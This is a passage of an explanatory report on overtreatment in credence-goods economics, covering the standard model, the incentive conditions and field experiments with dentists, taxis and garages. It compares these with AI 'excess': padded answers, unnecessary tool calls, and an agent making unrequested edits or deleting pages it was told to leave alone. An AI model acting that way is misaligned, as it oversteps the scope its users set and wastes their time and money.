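# Overtreatment in Credence Goods and Rater-Rewarded Excess in AI Outputs

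## What is overtreatment, and why can the customer not detect it?

Overtreatment is the sale of more service than the customer needs. For example, a car stalls because it is low on oil, and the garage replaces the engine. The car runs again, so the owner pays the larger bill and cannot tell that adding oil would have been enough. Economists have studied the practice since the 1970s, mostly in medicine and repair work, where the person who diagnoses the problem also sells the treatment or repair. AI systems do something similar when they pad their answers, explain things the reader doesn't need, or do work nobody asked for. It is not yet clear whether the economists' explanation also applies to these systems.

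Economists distinguish goods by when, if ever, a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, from experience qualities, which he cannot. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) classes wine as an experience good because the buyer learns its characteristics only by drinking it. It also lists ordinary goods, such as petrol, whose characteristics everyone already knows. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and often still does after the purchase.

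Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, point out that the customer can typically judge afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. They trace the difficulty to two facts in the 1973 article: the customer lacks the expertise to assess his own need, and having one person diagnose and treat is cheaper than splitting the job between two. A mechanic who has opened the gearbox to inspect it can repair it for little more, so the customer takes advice from the person who will profit from the repair.

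Some economists use "credence good" for products such as organic vegetables or dolphin-friendly tuna, where the buyer knows what he wants but cannot observe whether he got it. Dulleck and colleagues keep to the sense in which the buyer does not know what he needs. Overtreatment requires that sense because it consists of exploiting this ignorance.

### One problem, two treatments

The standard model comes from *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey that unified seemingly contradictory earlier models. A customer knows that he has a problem but not how serious it is. The problem is major with probability *h* and minor with probability 1 − *h*. The expert learns which it is through a diagnosis, then provides one of two treatments. The minor treatment cures only the minor problem, while the major treatment cures both but costs the expert more.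 The customer gets the same benefit *v* if either treatment cures him, and nothing otherwise.

For a car that needs either oil or a new engine, the customer observes the following:

| | Car needs oil (minor problem) | Car needs an engine (major problem) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert adds oil** | Car works (correct treatment) | Car does not work (undertreatment) |
| **Expert fits an engine** | Car works (overtreatment) | Car works (correct treatment) |

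Overtreatment is a costlier service than the customer needs. It solves the problem but wastes the difference in cost. Undertreatment is a service too small to solve the problem. Suppose a driver needs either oil or a new engine, and the mechanic provides one or the other. The car still fails only if the driver needed an engine and got oil, so he can detect undertreatment and infer from the failure what he needed. A driver who needed oil but got an engine leaves with a working car and a bill for an engine. So does a driver who needed the engine, and neither can tell from the car whether the engine was necessary.

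*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports market experiments with human and AI experts on this model. The benefit of a cure was 10, the minor treatment cost 2, the major treatment cost 6, and the chance of a major problem was one half. With these numbers, an expert who gives everyone the major treatment spends 4 too much on the half of her customers who have minor problems. The waste averages 2 per customer, and none of them has a complaint about the result. An expert who gives everyone the minor treatment saves 4 on each major case but loses the benefit of 10, a net loss of 6 that averages 3 per customer. Half of her customers come back with their problems unfixed. Because an honest expert gets no complaints about results either, customers can use complaints to identify the undertreating expert but not to distinguish the overtreating expert from the honest one.

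Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the general expressions. If Δ is the difference in cost between the two treatments, treating everybody for the major problem wastes (1 − *h*)Δ per customer on average, and treating everybody for the minor problem loses *h*(*v* − Δ).

The model treats undertreatment as visible to the customer and overtreatment as invisible. This is an idealisation, though a reasonable one for much repair work. The economist Winand Emons observes in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as a replacement for faulty ones. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that a patient who received too much treatment for a minor disease may fare worse than one who received the right treatment, and so might notice something. Visible failure is also ambiguous. Emons notes that a wisdom tooth can start to hurt although it was in perfect condition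 at the last checkup, so a toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

A customer cannot tell from the result whether he was overtreated, so he needs other evidence. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin their survey with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The part proves that a replacement took place, and a customer who can recognise a worn part can also check that the replacement was necessary. A patient with medical training may be able to judge the proposed treatment himself. Everyone else can pay for a second opinion, but this is not always practical. Chiu and Karni mention diagnoses that require an invasive procedure, which can cost too much to be worth repeating.

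### Overcharging, verifiability and liability

Overtreatment is easily confused with overcharging, which means billing for more than the expert provided. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) distinguishes the possible frauds using the example of a car with a broken cooler. The mechanic overtreats if he replaces the whole cooler when a new gasket would have solved the problem. He undertreats if he changes only the gasket when the cooler needs replacing, so that the leak returns after some days. He overcharges if he changes the gasket, as he should, but bills for a new cooler.

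Overcharging and overtreatment cause different losses. Overcharging at first only moves money from the customer to the mechanic, but it does wider damage later if people postpone or avoid repairs because they fear being overcharged. Overtreatment immediately uses up a cooler and hours of labour without benefiting the customer. Similarly, an unnecessary taxi detour wastes fuel and time, which a made-up surcharge on a direct ride does not.

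Two conditions limit what an expert can get away with. Verifiability means that the customer can see which service the expert performed, though not whether he needed it. The mechanic who hands over the old part provides it. Liability means that the expert must solve the problem, so that she cannot give the minor treatment to a customer with a major problem; a warranty has roughly this effect. Dulleck and colleagues combine the two conditions in all four possible ways, and the frauds still open to the expert are these:

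| Conditions in force | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | possible | possible | possible |
| Verifiability only | possible | possible | impossible |
| Liability only | impossible | possible | possible |
| Both | impossible | possible | impossible |

Overtreatment remains possible in every row. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain that the customer's benefit is the same with or without it, so a rule that responds to failed repairs is never triggered. Verifiability does not prevent it either, because the overtreating mechanic really did fit the engine and can prove it. Whether an expert gains by overtreating depends on the markup on each treatment, which is its price minus its cost to her.

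### How AI systems learn from ratings

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, acting on files, websites or other programs and taking the results into account before its next step. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to outside programs, such as a search engine or a code interpreter (a program that runs computer code), that send back results.

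People already ask AI systems for medical, financial and legal advice, and Erlei remarks that the model then becomes an expert whose expertise the customer cannot adequately evaluate. The customer is in the same position as a car owner at a garage. Readers of a chatbot's answer can, in a sense, verify what they received, because the whole answer is on the screen. They can also easily see which parts of an answer about train times they didn't need, but they probably can't do this with a ten-page analysis of their tenancy agreement.

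After the initial training on text, developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs over others. In preference training, they teach the model to produce outputs that raters prefer. A rater is a person who scores or compares AI outputs, typically by choosing the better of two answers to the same question. Human choices are expensive to collect and training requires a great many rewards, so developers use a limited set of choices to train a reward model. This model predicts which output raters would prefer and supplies the rewards from then on. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model is itself a language model and that developers can refine it later with further human feedback.

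The best-known version of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into two parts, reward modelling and fine-tuning. Reward modelling commonly relies on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

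1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and a 2-point lead gives answer A a chance of about 88%. The developers fit the reward model so that these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. During fine-tuning, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how these scores are used to adjust the language model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. The adjustments make answers of the preferred kind more likely. The reward model's only information about the person asking is what raters chose on that person's behalf, and a rater may know no more about what that person needs than a car owner knows about what repairs the car needs.

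Some rewards involve no rater. When a program can check a task's result, as with a sum or software that must pass a set of tests, developers can use an outcome-only reward, which depends only on whether the final result is correct. A correct answer earns the same reward after ten steps as after a hundred, much as the driver's benefit is *v* with either the oil or the engine, provided the car runs.

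A language model can also replace the human rater in comparing answers. Researchers give an existing model two answers and instructions for choosing between them, a practice that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) connects with the cost of human preference data. A model used this way is called an LLM (large language model) judge. The instructions for MT-Bench, an early chatbot evaluation, list depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider, but also include the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." More detail usually takes more words, so the two instructions are hard to follow together. An LLM judge or human rater that favors longer outputs more than their content justifies has a length bias.

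### What counts as excess

This report calls the AI counterpart of overtreatment "excess", a term that doesn't suggest fraud, because a system may do too much simply as a result of how its developers trained it. Excess is the part of an AI system's output or actions that goes beyond the need and takes someone's time or money or exposes them to risk. As with a car, the need is the service, answer or set of actions that fully solves the problem with the least time, money and risk. Length alone doesn't show excess, because a hard question may require a long answer, while half of a two-line answer may be unnecessary.

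Padded length is extra words without extra content. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. A padded answer contains a compliment on the question, the time of six minutes, the same time again in a closing summary, and an offer to help with other eggs. Needless elaboration adds content that may be accurate and interesting but that the question did not call for. An elaborated answer includes the six minutes along with a history of the egg timer, cooking times for quail and goose eggs, and a paragraph on boiling water at high altitude. A cook in La Paz would need the paragraph on altitude, so nobody can identify the excess from the text of the answer alone.

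An agent's excess can also include actions. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to correct a misspelt street name on her website. The agent corrects it, but also rewrites the page of opening hours in a friendlier tone and changes the colour of the menu. She didn't request the last two changes, and she now has to check three changes instead of one. If the misspelling also appears on the contact page, however, correcting it there is not excess, because she needs it fixed even though she didn't mention that page.

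Unnecessary tool calls are requests to outside programs that the task did not require, as when a model runs four web searches to name the capital of France. The user waits longer, and somebody pays for the searches. Whether a call was unnecessary is hard to judge, because a search that finds nothing new may still have been worth running, just as a blood test that comes back normal may have been worth doing. Erlei's version of the economic model avoids this difficulty by giving the expert a free diagnosis that is always right. A language model has no such diagnosis, so it seems fairer to judge a tool call by what could be known beforehand than by what it returned.

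The comparison with overtreatment also has a limit, because Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that overtreatment and undertreatment are well defined only where services rank from lower to higher. When a service simply doesn't fit, as when a financial adviser recommends the wrong sort of fund, they call it mistreatment. An AI answer to a question nobody asked is also mistreatment in this sense, because shortening it would not make it the right answer.

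Excess also differs from acting without permission. An action is excessive if solving the problem didn't require it, whether or not the user or the system's owner allowed it. Nobody had forbidden the history of the egg timer, for example, but the answer didn't need it. If an agent logs in to an account the shop owner told it to leave alone, because that is the only way to correct the street name, it acts without permission but does nothing excessive. If the owner told the agent to change only the address and it also deletes some old product pages, the deletion is both unnecessary and forbidden. A setting that makes the agent ask before it deletes anything would catch that deletion, but it would not keep unneeded material like the egg timer's history out of an answer.

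## When does it pay an expert to do more than is needed?

An expert profits from overtreating when the major treatment has a larger markup than the minor one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer derive this condition for experts whose work the customer can see and who must solve the problem. Liability obliges such an expert to give the major treatment for a major problem, so she has a real choice only when the customer's problem is minor. Let *p* and *c* be the price and cost of the minor treatment, and *P* and *C* those of the major treatment. She earns *p* − *c* by treating him correctly and *P* − *C* by overtreating him, so she overtreats if

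*P* − *C* > *p* − *c*.

This is the same as *P* − *p* > *C* − *c*, which means the major treatment adds more to the bill than to her costs.

We can return to the garage with the benefit, costs and odds from Erlei's experiments. A working car is worth 10 to the driver, oil costs the mechanic 2, and an engine costs her 6. Half of the cars need oil and the other half need an engine. Suppose she charges 3 for oil and 8 for an engine, and a driver who takes the bus instead gets 1.6. Her markup is 1 on oil and 2 on an engine, so the condition holds.

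If the mechanic is honest, drivers pay 5.5 on average and have a net benefit of 4.5, while she earns 1.5 per driver. If she fits an engine in every car, each driver pays 8 and has a net benefit of 2, and she earns 2. Drivers are then 2.5 worse off on average, while she is only 0.5 better off. The difference of 2 is wasted on engines for cars that needed only oil. Even a driver who knows that he will get an engine whatever is wrong still comes in, because his net benefit of 2 is more than the 1.6 he would get from taking the bus. The mechanic could raise the price of an engine to 8.4 before the driver would prefer the bus.

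High prices alone don't give a mechanic a reason to overtreat. If she charged 6 for oil and 9 for an engine, drivers would pay more on average than under honest service at 3 and 8. But she would earn 4 on oil and only 3 on an engine, so she would have no reason to fit an engine that a car didn't need. Her incentive depends only on whether the difference in price exceeds the difference in cost, so the same condition could apply to a language model if raters' extra reward for a longer answer exceeds the extra cost of producing it.

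The model's expert cares only about money. Dulleck and Kerschbamer remark that some guilt about giving the wrong treatment would not change their results, as long as it is too weak to outweigh the profit. In the example, the mechanic earns 1 more by overtreating a driver than by treating him correctly, so she stays honest if her guilt about cheating him would outweigh that extra 1.

### Why visible work matters

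Suppose now that the driver leaves his car with the mechanic and can't tell what she did to it. He pays only if the car runs. If the car needs oil, the mechanic can now add oil and bill for an engine. She earns 8 − 2 = 6 this way, compared with 2 for fitting the engine and 1 for adding oil and billing for it. Fitting the engine costs her 4 more than adding oil and brings in nothing extra, because the driver pays 8 either way. Under liability alone, an expert can still overtreat, but she would earn less than by overcharging. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that overtreatment is a problem only where something prevents overcharging.

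The averages per driver at prices of 3 and 8 are:

| What the mechanic does | Driver gets | Mechanic earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats and bills honestly | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Fits an engine in every car (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Adds oil where oil is enough, but always bills for an engine (overcharging) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Both frauds leave the driver equally badly off, but only overtreatment reduces the combined payoff of driver and mechanic. If the prices stay at 3 and 8, a driver who insists on seeing the old part makes the mechanic scrap a sound engine that she would otherwise have only pretended to replace. He still ends up with 2, and her profit falls from 4 to 2. Asking for the part protects him only if he can also tell that it was still good, or if it leads the mechanic to change her prices.

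Overtreatment is nearly the only fraud open to a taxi driver. The meter records time and distance, and the passenger pays on arrival, so the driver can neither charge for kilometres she didn't drive nor stop halfway. She can still take a longer route, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that she will try this only with a passenger who seems to be a stranger in the city. The usual fixed charge at the start of a ride discourages detours because it makes several short rides more attractive to her than one long one.

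Medical patients often see only part of their treatment. A patient under anaesthetic sees nothing of the operation, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubt that most people could say whether a dentist gave them a root canal and a crown or just the crown. A medical bill that is too high may therefore reflect either kind of fraud, since the bill alone does not show whether the unnecessary work was done or only billed.

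If the work is hidden and the mechanic isn't liable for the result either, she does even less. She adds oil to every car and bills every driver for an engine. A driver who expects this would be paying 8 for a one-in-two chance of a benefit of 10, an average loss of 3, so he doesn't go to her. Trade can continue only if the price falls far enough to make oil alone worth the risk.

### Why posted prices do not always prevent it

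But a driver can tell from the price list that the mechanic earns more on engines, and can take his car to someone who doesn't. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that every expert chooses equal markups and treats honestly if customers are alike, they stay with the expert who diagnoses them, and they can see the work. With prices of 6 and 10, for example, the mechanic earns 4 on either job and the driver still gets 2 on average, so the mechanic doubles her profit by giving up overtreatment. Competition between garages would then push both markups to zero.

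Dulleck and Kerschbamer infer that the customer's ignorance alone cannot explain cheating. Something must also keep experts from choosing equal markups or keep customers from responding to them.

Regulated fees are the simplest case. If an authority fixes the prices at 3 and 8, the mechanic can't switch to 6 and 10, although she would earn more and the driver would be no worse off than when she overtreats him. In the 1973 article that introduced credence goods, experts add unnecessary services until the risk of losing the customer cancels the extra profit. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that this outcome holds only if the payoffs are fixed from outside. Fees seem to influence treatment in practice too. In one study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, the share of caesarean births responds to the difference in fees between caesarean and natural delivery.

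An authority could impose equal markups itself. In *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023), the best outcomes under imposed prices have equal markups and an expert who reveals the diagnosis. But the authority has to know the costs and keep up with them. If it sets fees of 6 for oil and 10 for an engine, and a new hoist then cuts the cost of fitting an engine from 6 to 4, the markup on an engine rises from 4 to 6 while the markup on oil stays at 4. The garage then has a reason to overtreat.

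Insurance weakens the customer's response. Suppose an insurer pays 80% of every repair bill at the original prices of 3 and 8. Honest service then costs the driver 1.1 on average, and getting an engine every time costs him 1.6, so constant overtreatment costs him an extra 0.5 instead of 2.5. He has little reason to look for a garage with equal markups, and a garage gains little by offering them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that patients may even ask for more than they need when the treatment is pleasant, such as a massage. The side effects of chemotherapy give patients a strong reason to avoid unnecessary treatment, whoever pays.

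Prices can influence a customer's choice of expert only if he knows them beforehand. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a 1999 model by Hugh Richardson in which the expert commits only to the price of the basic treatment. Our mechanic might advertise an oil service for 3, open the bonnet, and say that the car needs a new engine, which costs 5 more. The driver knows this could be true, so he agrees, and the mechanic collects an extra 5 for work that adds 4 to her costs. In Richardson's model, every customer who accepts treatment gets the stronger version, regardless of the diagnosis.

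Even a complete price list may not be enough, because the driver has to compare markups, and for that he also needs to know what oil and engines cost the mechanic. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call it a very strong assumption that he knows these costs, and say they adopt it because every model of visible treatment relies on it. The assumption seems least plausible for the people who need an expert, because a driver who can't tell whether his engine is worn out probably doesn't know the wholesale price of a new one.

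The result also assumes that an expert who earns the same on both treatments will choose the right one. Equal markups give her no financial reason to cheat or to be careful. If she is liable for the outcome, she can remove any doubt that she will choose correctly by making the markup on the major treatment slightly smaller. Without liability, the smaller markup would tempt her to undertreat, so the markups must be exactly equal.

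Finally, a seller may overtreat because its customers differ. Suppose a garage without competitors serves some drivers whose cars probably need only oil and others whose cars probably need an engine, and can't tell them apart in advance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the garage does best by posting two offers. One combines an honest diagnosis with equal markups at a fairly high price. The other sells engines at a bargain price without a serious diagnosis. Drivers with old, failing cars take the bargain, and some of them get an engine they didn't need. Drivers who expect a minor problem stay with the honest offer, since even a cheap engine costs more than the oil they will probably need. The garage accepts the waste because an honest offer at the lower price would also attract the drivers who now pay the higher one. This strategy works only for a seller with market power, so price competition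 between garages eliminates it.

### Idle capacity

Markups also change with how busy the expert is. Winand Emons's *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* models an expert who has already committed a fixed number of hours to the work and charges separately for diagnosis and repair. If she has enough customers to fill her day and earns the same per hour from both activities, an unnecessary repair gains her nothing, because it takes time from another customer. If she has too few customers, that time would go unused, so any money from an unnecessary repair is profit, and she repairs products that were in good condition. If she has too many customers, she may skip necessary repairs when diagnosis earns more per hour.

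In the garage example, suppose the mechanic's own time accounts for 1 of the 2 that oil costs her and 3 of the 6 that an engine costs her. When the garage is full, she earns 4 on either job at prices of 6 and 10, so she has no reason to overtreat. On a quiet day her time costs her nothing, because no other customer is waiting for it. Her costs are effectively 1 and 3, so at the same prices she earns 5 on oil and 7 on an engine, which gives her a reason to overtreat.

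This also casts doubt on one piece of evidence for equal markups. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that many car repairers set standard times for each job and charge a uniform hourly rate, which they suggest may amount to a uniform margin. An hourly rate equalises what the garage earns per hour, so a garage with more work than it can handle gains nothing by choosing the longer job. But when the workshop is half empty, the longer job brings in more. Dulleck and Kerschbamer recognise the same difficulty with taxis. A detour at rush hour costs the driver another fare, while at a quiet time it costs her almost nothing, so a tariff that stays the same all day can't discourage detours equally well at both times.

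Emons himself does not predict widespread overtreatment. In his model, customers observe prices and market shares and use both to judge what each expert has to gain. If the experts in a market have more hours than customers need, competition also drives prices down to zero, the cost of using an otherwise idle hour. Experts then earn nothing from repairs, so they are honest even when they have idle time. Idle capacity therefore leads to overtreatment only where something else, such as a regulated fee, keeps the price of the extra work above its cost.

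### Costly second opinions

A second opinion can be a check on an expert who always recommends the major treatment. Suppose oil costs 3 and an engine costs 8. If the first mechanic tells everyone they need an engine, a driver has a one-in-two chance of needing only oil. An honest second mechanic would save him 5 in that case, or 2.5 on average. He should get a second opinion if it costs him less than 2.5, including the trip, the wait and the labour of taking things apart again. If it costs more, he has no reason to get one, so the possibility doesn't deter the first mechanic.

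*Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993) examines how customers' search for several opinions and experts' concern for their reputation each keep experts honest. Which has the stronger effect depends on the combined cost of search and diagnosis. Search can also lead experts to specialise. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version of the model, some garages sell oil at cost and price engines so high that a driver who is told he needs one will leave. These garages gain nothing from a false diagnosis. Drivers go there first, and those with major problems move on to a garage that sells engines. This stops the fraud, but half of the drivers in our example pay for two diagnoses.

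In Wolinsky's model, however, customers can't see the work, so second opinions prevent overcharging rather than overtreatment. *Searching for Treatment* (Obradovits and Plaickner, 2020) shows how search costs can produce overtreatment when the work is visible and the expert is liable. Customers learn the price only after they arrive. The expert is the only seller of major treatments, while many small firms sell minor ones without offering a diagnosis. For instance, a mechanic who finds a snapped V-belt can't charge much for a new one, because belts are cheap everywhere, so she may report a broken engine part instead.

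The prices of 3 and 8 could arise if any shop sells oil for 2 and another trip costs the driver 1. A driver who learns from the mechanic that he needs oil will go to a shop if she charges more than 3, so her markup on oil can't exceed 1. No shop competes with her on engines, and she earns 2 on each.

The driver can try oil first anyway. If the mechanic recommends an engine to everyone, the trip and the oil cost the driver 3, and half the time he must come back and pay another 9 for the return trip and the engine. That averages 7.5, which is less than 8, so he leaves. The mechanic would then lose every customer who needed only oil, so he can't keep recommending engines to everyone. Obradovits and Plaickner find that in such cases the expert overtreats some of the time and customers accept some of the time. This adds more waste, because some people with major problems buy a minor treatment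 that doesn't work and then return to the expert. If 60% of the cars needed an engine, trying oil first would cost 8.4 on average, so drivers would accept the recommendation and the mechanic could overtreat everyone who needed only oil.

More expensive search can make the expert honest. If the trip to the shop cost 3 instead of 1, the mechanic could charge 5 for oil and earn 3, more than the 2 she earns on an engine priced at 8. Obradovits and Plaickner find that experts recommend the right treatment when search costs are high, although customers may then decide that consulting an expert isn't worth it. Adding experts often doesn't help, because customers can't compare their prices without visiting them.

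Second opinions are therefore a less reliable remedy than they first appear, and later work supports this. In *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (2026), experts compete on both prices and recommendations, but they may still overstate the problem and recommend an unnecessary treatment. Chiu and Karni's result is bleaker: when customers differ in their search costs and patience and the expert can't observe either, their model has no equilibrium without fraud.

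### Keeping the customer uninformed

An honest diagnosis of a minor problem is useful to the customer even if he buys nothing. A driver who knows that he needs oil, for example, can compare prices. Alger and Salanié (2006), in *A Theory of Fraud and Overtreatment in Experts Markets*, argue that experts overtreat to withhold this knowledge, because a customer who doesn't know what he needs is less likely to look for a better price elsewhere. The unnecessary work may therefore be worth doing even if it isn't especially profitable in itself.

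Alger and Salanié's explanation requires neither a monopoly nor regulated fees, because their market is otherwise purely competitive. It does require that customers can turn down a recommendation, but this is not enough. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that when customers can see all the work and experts can set prices freely, experts remain honest even if customers can walk away. Prices close to cost leave customers nothing to gain by searching. The difference seems to be how much the customer can see. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe Alger and Salanié's case as an intermediate one, in which the customer can verify only some of what goes into the treatment. An example is a garage bill on which the driver can check the parts but has to take the hours on trust.

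A monopolist can also gain by leaving customers uninformed, even if she posts her prices and they can see all the work. Hu and Lei drop the assumption that a cure is worth the same whatever the problem was. Suppose a cure is worth 5 to a driver with a minor problem and 15 to one with a major problem, so the average is still 10, and staying away is worth nothing. The mechanic would like to charge 5 for oil and 15 for an engine, but her markups would then be 3 and 9, so no driver would believe her when she recommended an engine. To be believed, she needs equal markups, and because she can't charge more than 5 for oil, the best she can do is charge 5 and 9, for a profit of 3 per driver.

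If instead she tells drivers nothing useful and sells everyone an engine, each driver will pay up to 10, the average value of a cure, and she earns 4. Overtreatment is more profitable here even though the drivers have read the price list and understand what she will do. In Hu and Lei's model, the turning point with these numbers is a 40% chance of a major problem. Below that, so few drivers have a major problem that the most they will pay for an engine leaves her a profit of less than 3, and she does better with equal markups and an honest diagnosis.

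## How common is overtreatment among human experts, and do customers reward it?

In undercover experiments, the share of experts who did or recommended unnecessary work has ranged from zero in a group of Austrian computer shops whose customers paid their own bills to 70% among health care providers in India. This range reflects both real differences between trades and differences in what the researchers counted.

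Ordinary records don't show how common overtreatment is, because they list what the expert did but not what the customer needed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a study of Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, in which doctors ordered many more MRI scans after buying their own scanners. Some of the extra scans were probably unnecessary, but others may have gone to patients who would otherwise have put off a trip to the hospital. To avoid this ambiguity, economists send out undercover customers with a problem the economists already know, often because they caused it.

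### Dentists with free appointments

In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one man in his twenties to 180 dentists chosen at random from the 865 in the canton of Zurich. The slight decay between two of his teeth had not gone deeper than the enamel, and Swiss guidelines advise against a filling at that stage. Four dentists working with the researchers examined him and independently agreed that he should keep brushing and have the spot checked in a year. He showed the same x-ray at every visit, and a second x-ray after the study confirmed that the decay had not advanced.

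Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. Some recommended as many as six, and together they named at least 13 different teeth. Their cost estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, or about $550. The patient never had the work done, so the 28% is a rate of recommendations, and some of these dentists might have changed their minds before drilling.

The results fit the theory that idle capacity leads to overtreatment. Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. Neither the number of competing dentists nearby nor the practice's general price level made a measurable difference. Gottschalk and colleagues had expected the price level not to matter, because an idle dentist gains from any filling priced above its cost. The Swiss tariff helps keep fillings priced above cost. It assigns each treatment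 a narrow range of points, and a practice must charge the same price per point for all treatments, so it can't cut the price of fillings alone.

However, waiting times were not randomly assigned. A dentist may have free appointments because patients think she is bad at her job, and a bad dentist may also misread x-rays. Gottschalk and colleagues chose a case that their four advisers considered almost impossible to get wrong, but they concede that they can't rule out diagnostic error. In a laboratory market, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2020) found that sellers provided the efficient service less often when the diagnosis was uncertain (*Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets*).

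The best evidence that error was not the whole explanation is that dentists' recommendations varied with the patient's clothes. On some visits he wore a good suit and an expensive watch, and on others he wore cheap clothes and an old backpack. When he didn't mention getting advice elsewhere, 9 of 45 dentists recommended fillings when he wore the suit, and 17 of 45 did when he wore the cheap clothes. Dentists who simply misread the x-ray should have done so equally often in both cases. It is unclear why the patient fared worse when he looked poorer, since one would expect a dentist to try an unnecessary filling on a patient who can afford it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer count all 50 recommendations as fraudulent, but the experiment can't establish that all of them were.

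Gottschalk and colleagues also worked out when a second opinion is worth the money. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of needing a filling before seeing a dentist. If dentists recommend one to every patient who needs it and to 28% of those who don't, the probability that a patient who hears the recommendation needs the filling is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.28), or about 60%. If he doesn't need it, a second dentist has a 72% chance of saying so, which saves him 535 francs. His expected saving is therefore about 150 francs, more than the 93 francs another check-up costs. A second opinion stops being worthwhile when the initial chance reaches 47%, or 32% if the trip and lost time cost another 50 francs. These figures assume that the second dentist is no more likely than any other to repeat the first one's mistake.

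Other medical markets look worse. Gottschalk and colleagues cite an audit in India in which test patients described the symptoms of one of three diseases, and 70% of providers gave an unnecessary treatment. Many of the private providers had no medical qualifications, so incompetence probably explains much of that figure.

### Taxi detours and car repairs

Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, measured detours in Athens. Two of the experimenters, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), describe the method in *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*. Three passengers with GPS loggers took taxis from the same stand to the same destination, one right after another. One gave only the destination, in Greek. Another added, also in Greek, that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. The researchers treated the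 shortest of the three routes as the one the passengers needed. They also calculated the correct fare for each route, so they could measure overcharging separately from detours.

Over 348 rides, drivers took both kinds of stranger on longer detours than the local passenger. Detours were about equally long for the Greek stranger and the foreigner, as expected, since neither seemed to know the way. On average, the detours made up roughly 5% of the distance and cost less than 1 euro. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that about 45% of the drivers took a detour, but this figure includes short ones, and a wrong turn can easily add a few hundred metres. The difference between strangers and locals is better evidence of intent, because a driver who doesn't know the streets would get lost with either.

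Overcharging was less common but cost its victims more, adding about 3 euros when it happened. It occurred on 23% of the foreigner's rides and 6% of the Greek passengers' rides. The meter therefore protects passengers less well than the theory suggests, because they also need to know the night rate and the surcharges. Drivers still billed the foreigner correctly on 77% of rides, although they could hardly have expected to see him again.

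Garages often miss real defects as well as recommending unnecessary repairs. In a 2012 experiment by Henry Schneider, reviewed by Kerschbamer and Sutter, an undercover customer made 91 garage visits with a car that had prearranged defects (a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing taillight). He asked each mechanic to inspect the car thoroughly, recommend repairs and estimate the price. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that mechanics recommended completely unnecessary repairs in about 30% of cases and missed at least one of the real defects in about 80%. A garage earns nothing by overlooking a missing taillight, so many of these mechanics must have been careless or unskilled, and they may have recommended some of the unnecessary repairs by mistake.

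Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give a higher figure for the same experiment, reporting that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The difference may arise because they count repairs rather than visits. They also quote an official American estimate that about half of car repairs are unnecessary.

Schneider also tested whether the hope of repeat business keeps mechanics honest. On some visits he had moving boxes in the car and said he was leaving town. On others he gave an address near the garage and said he was looking for a regular mechanic. As a potential regular customer he paid a diagnosis fee of about $38, compared with $60 when he said he was leaving, but he got no better diagnosis and no different repair recommendations. The garages seem to have competed for his business on the fee, the one thing he could easily judge.

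Overtreatment may also be partly a habit. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a laboratory market in which 96 car mechanics and 140 students acted as sellers under identical rules. At first, the mechanics provided unnecessary service more often than the students, but the gap closed as they repeated the game. Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that mechanics bring this habit from work, where overtreatment usually goes unnoticed.

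### When somebody else pays

Austrian computer shops charged more for the same fault when the customer seemed to have less reason to care about the bill. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) disabled a memory module in identical refurbished computers, which produced an error message that any technician should understand. Undercover customers took the computers to 61 shops, about a quarter of those in the country. Every customer asked for a bill, and at randomly selected shops they added that it was for an insurer. The average price was 70 euros without this remark and 129 euros with it.

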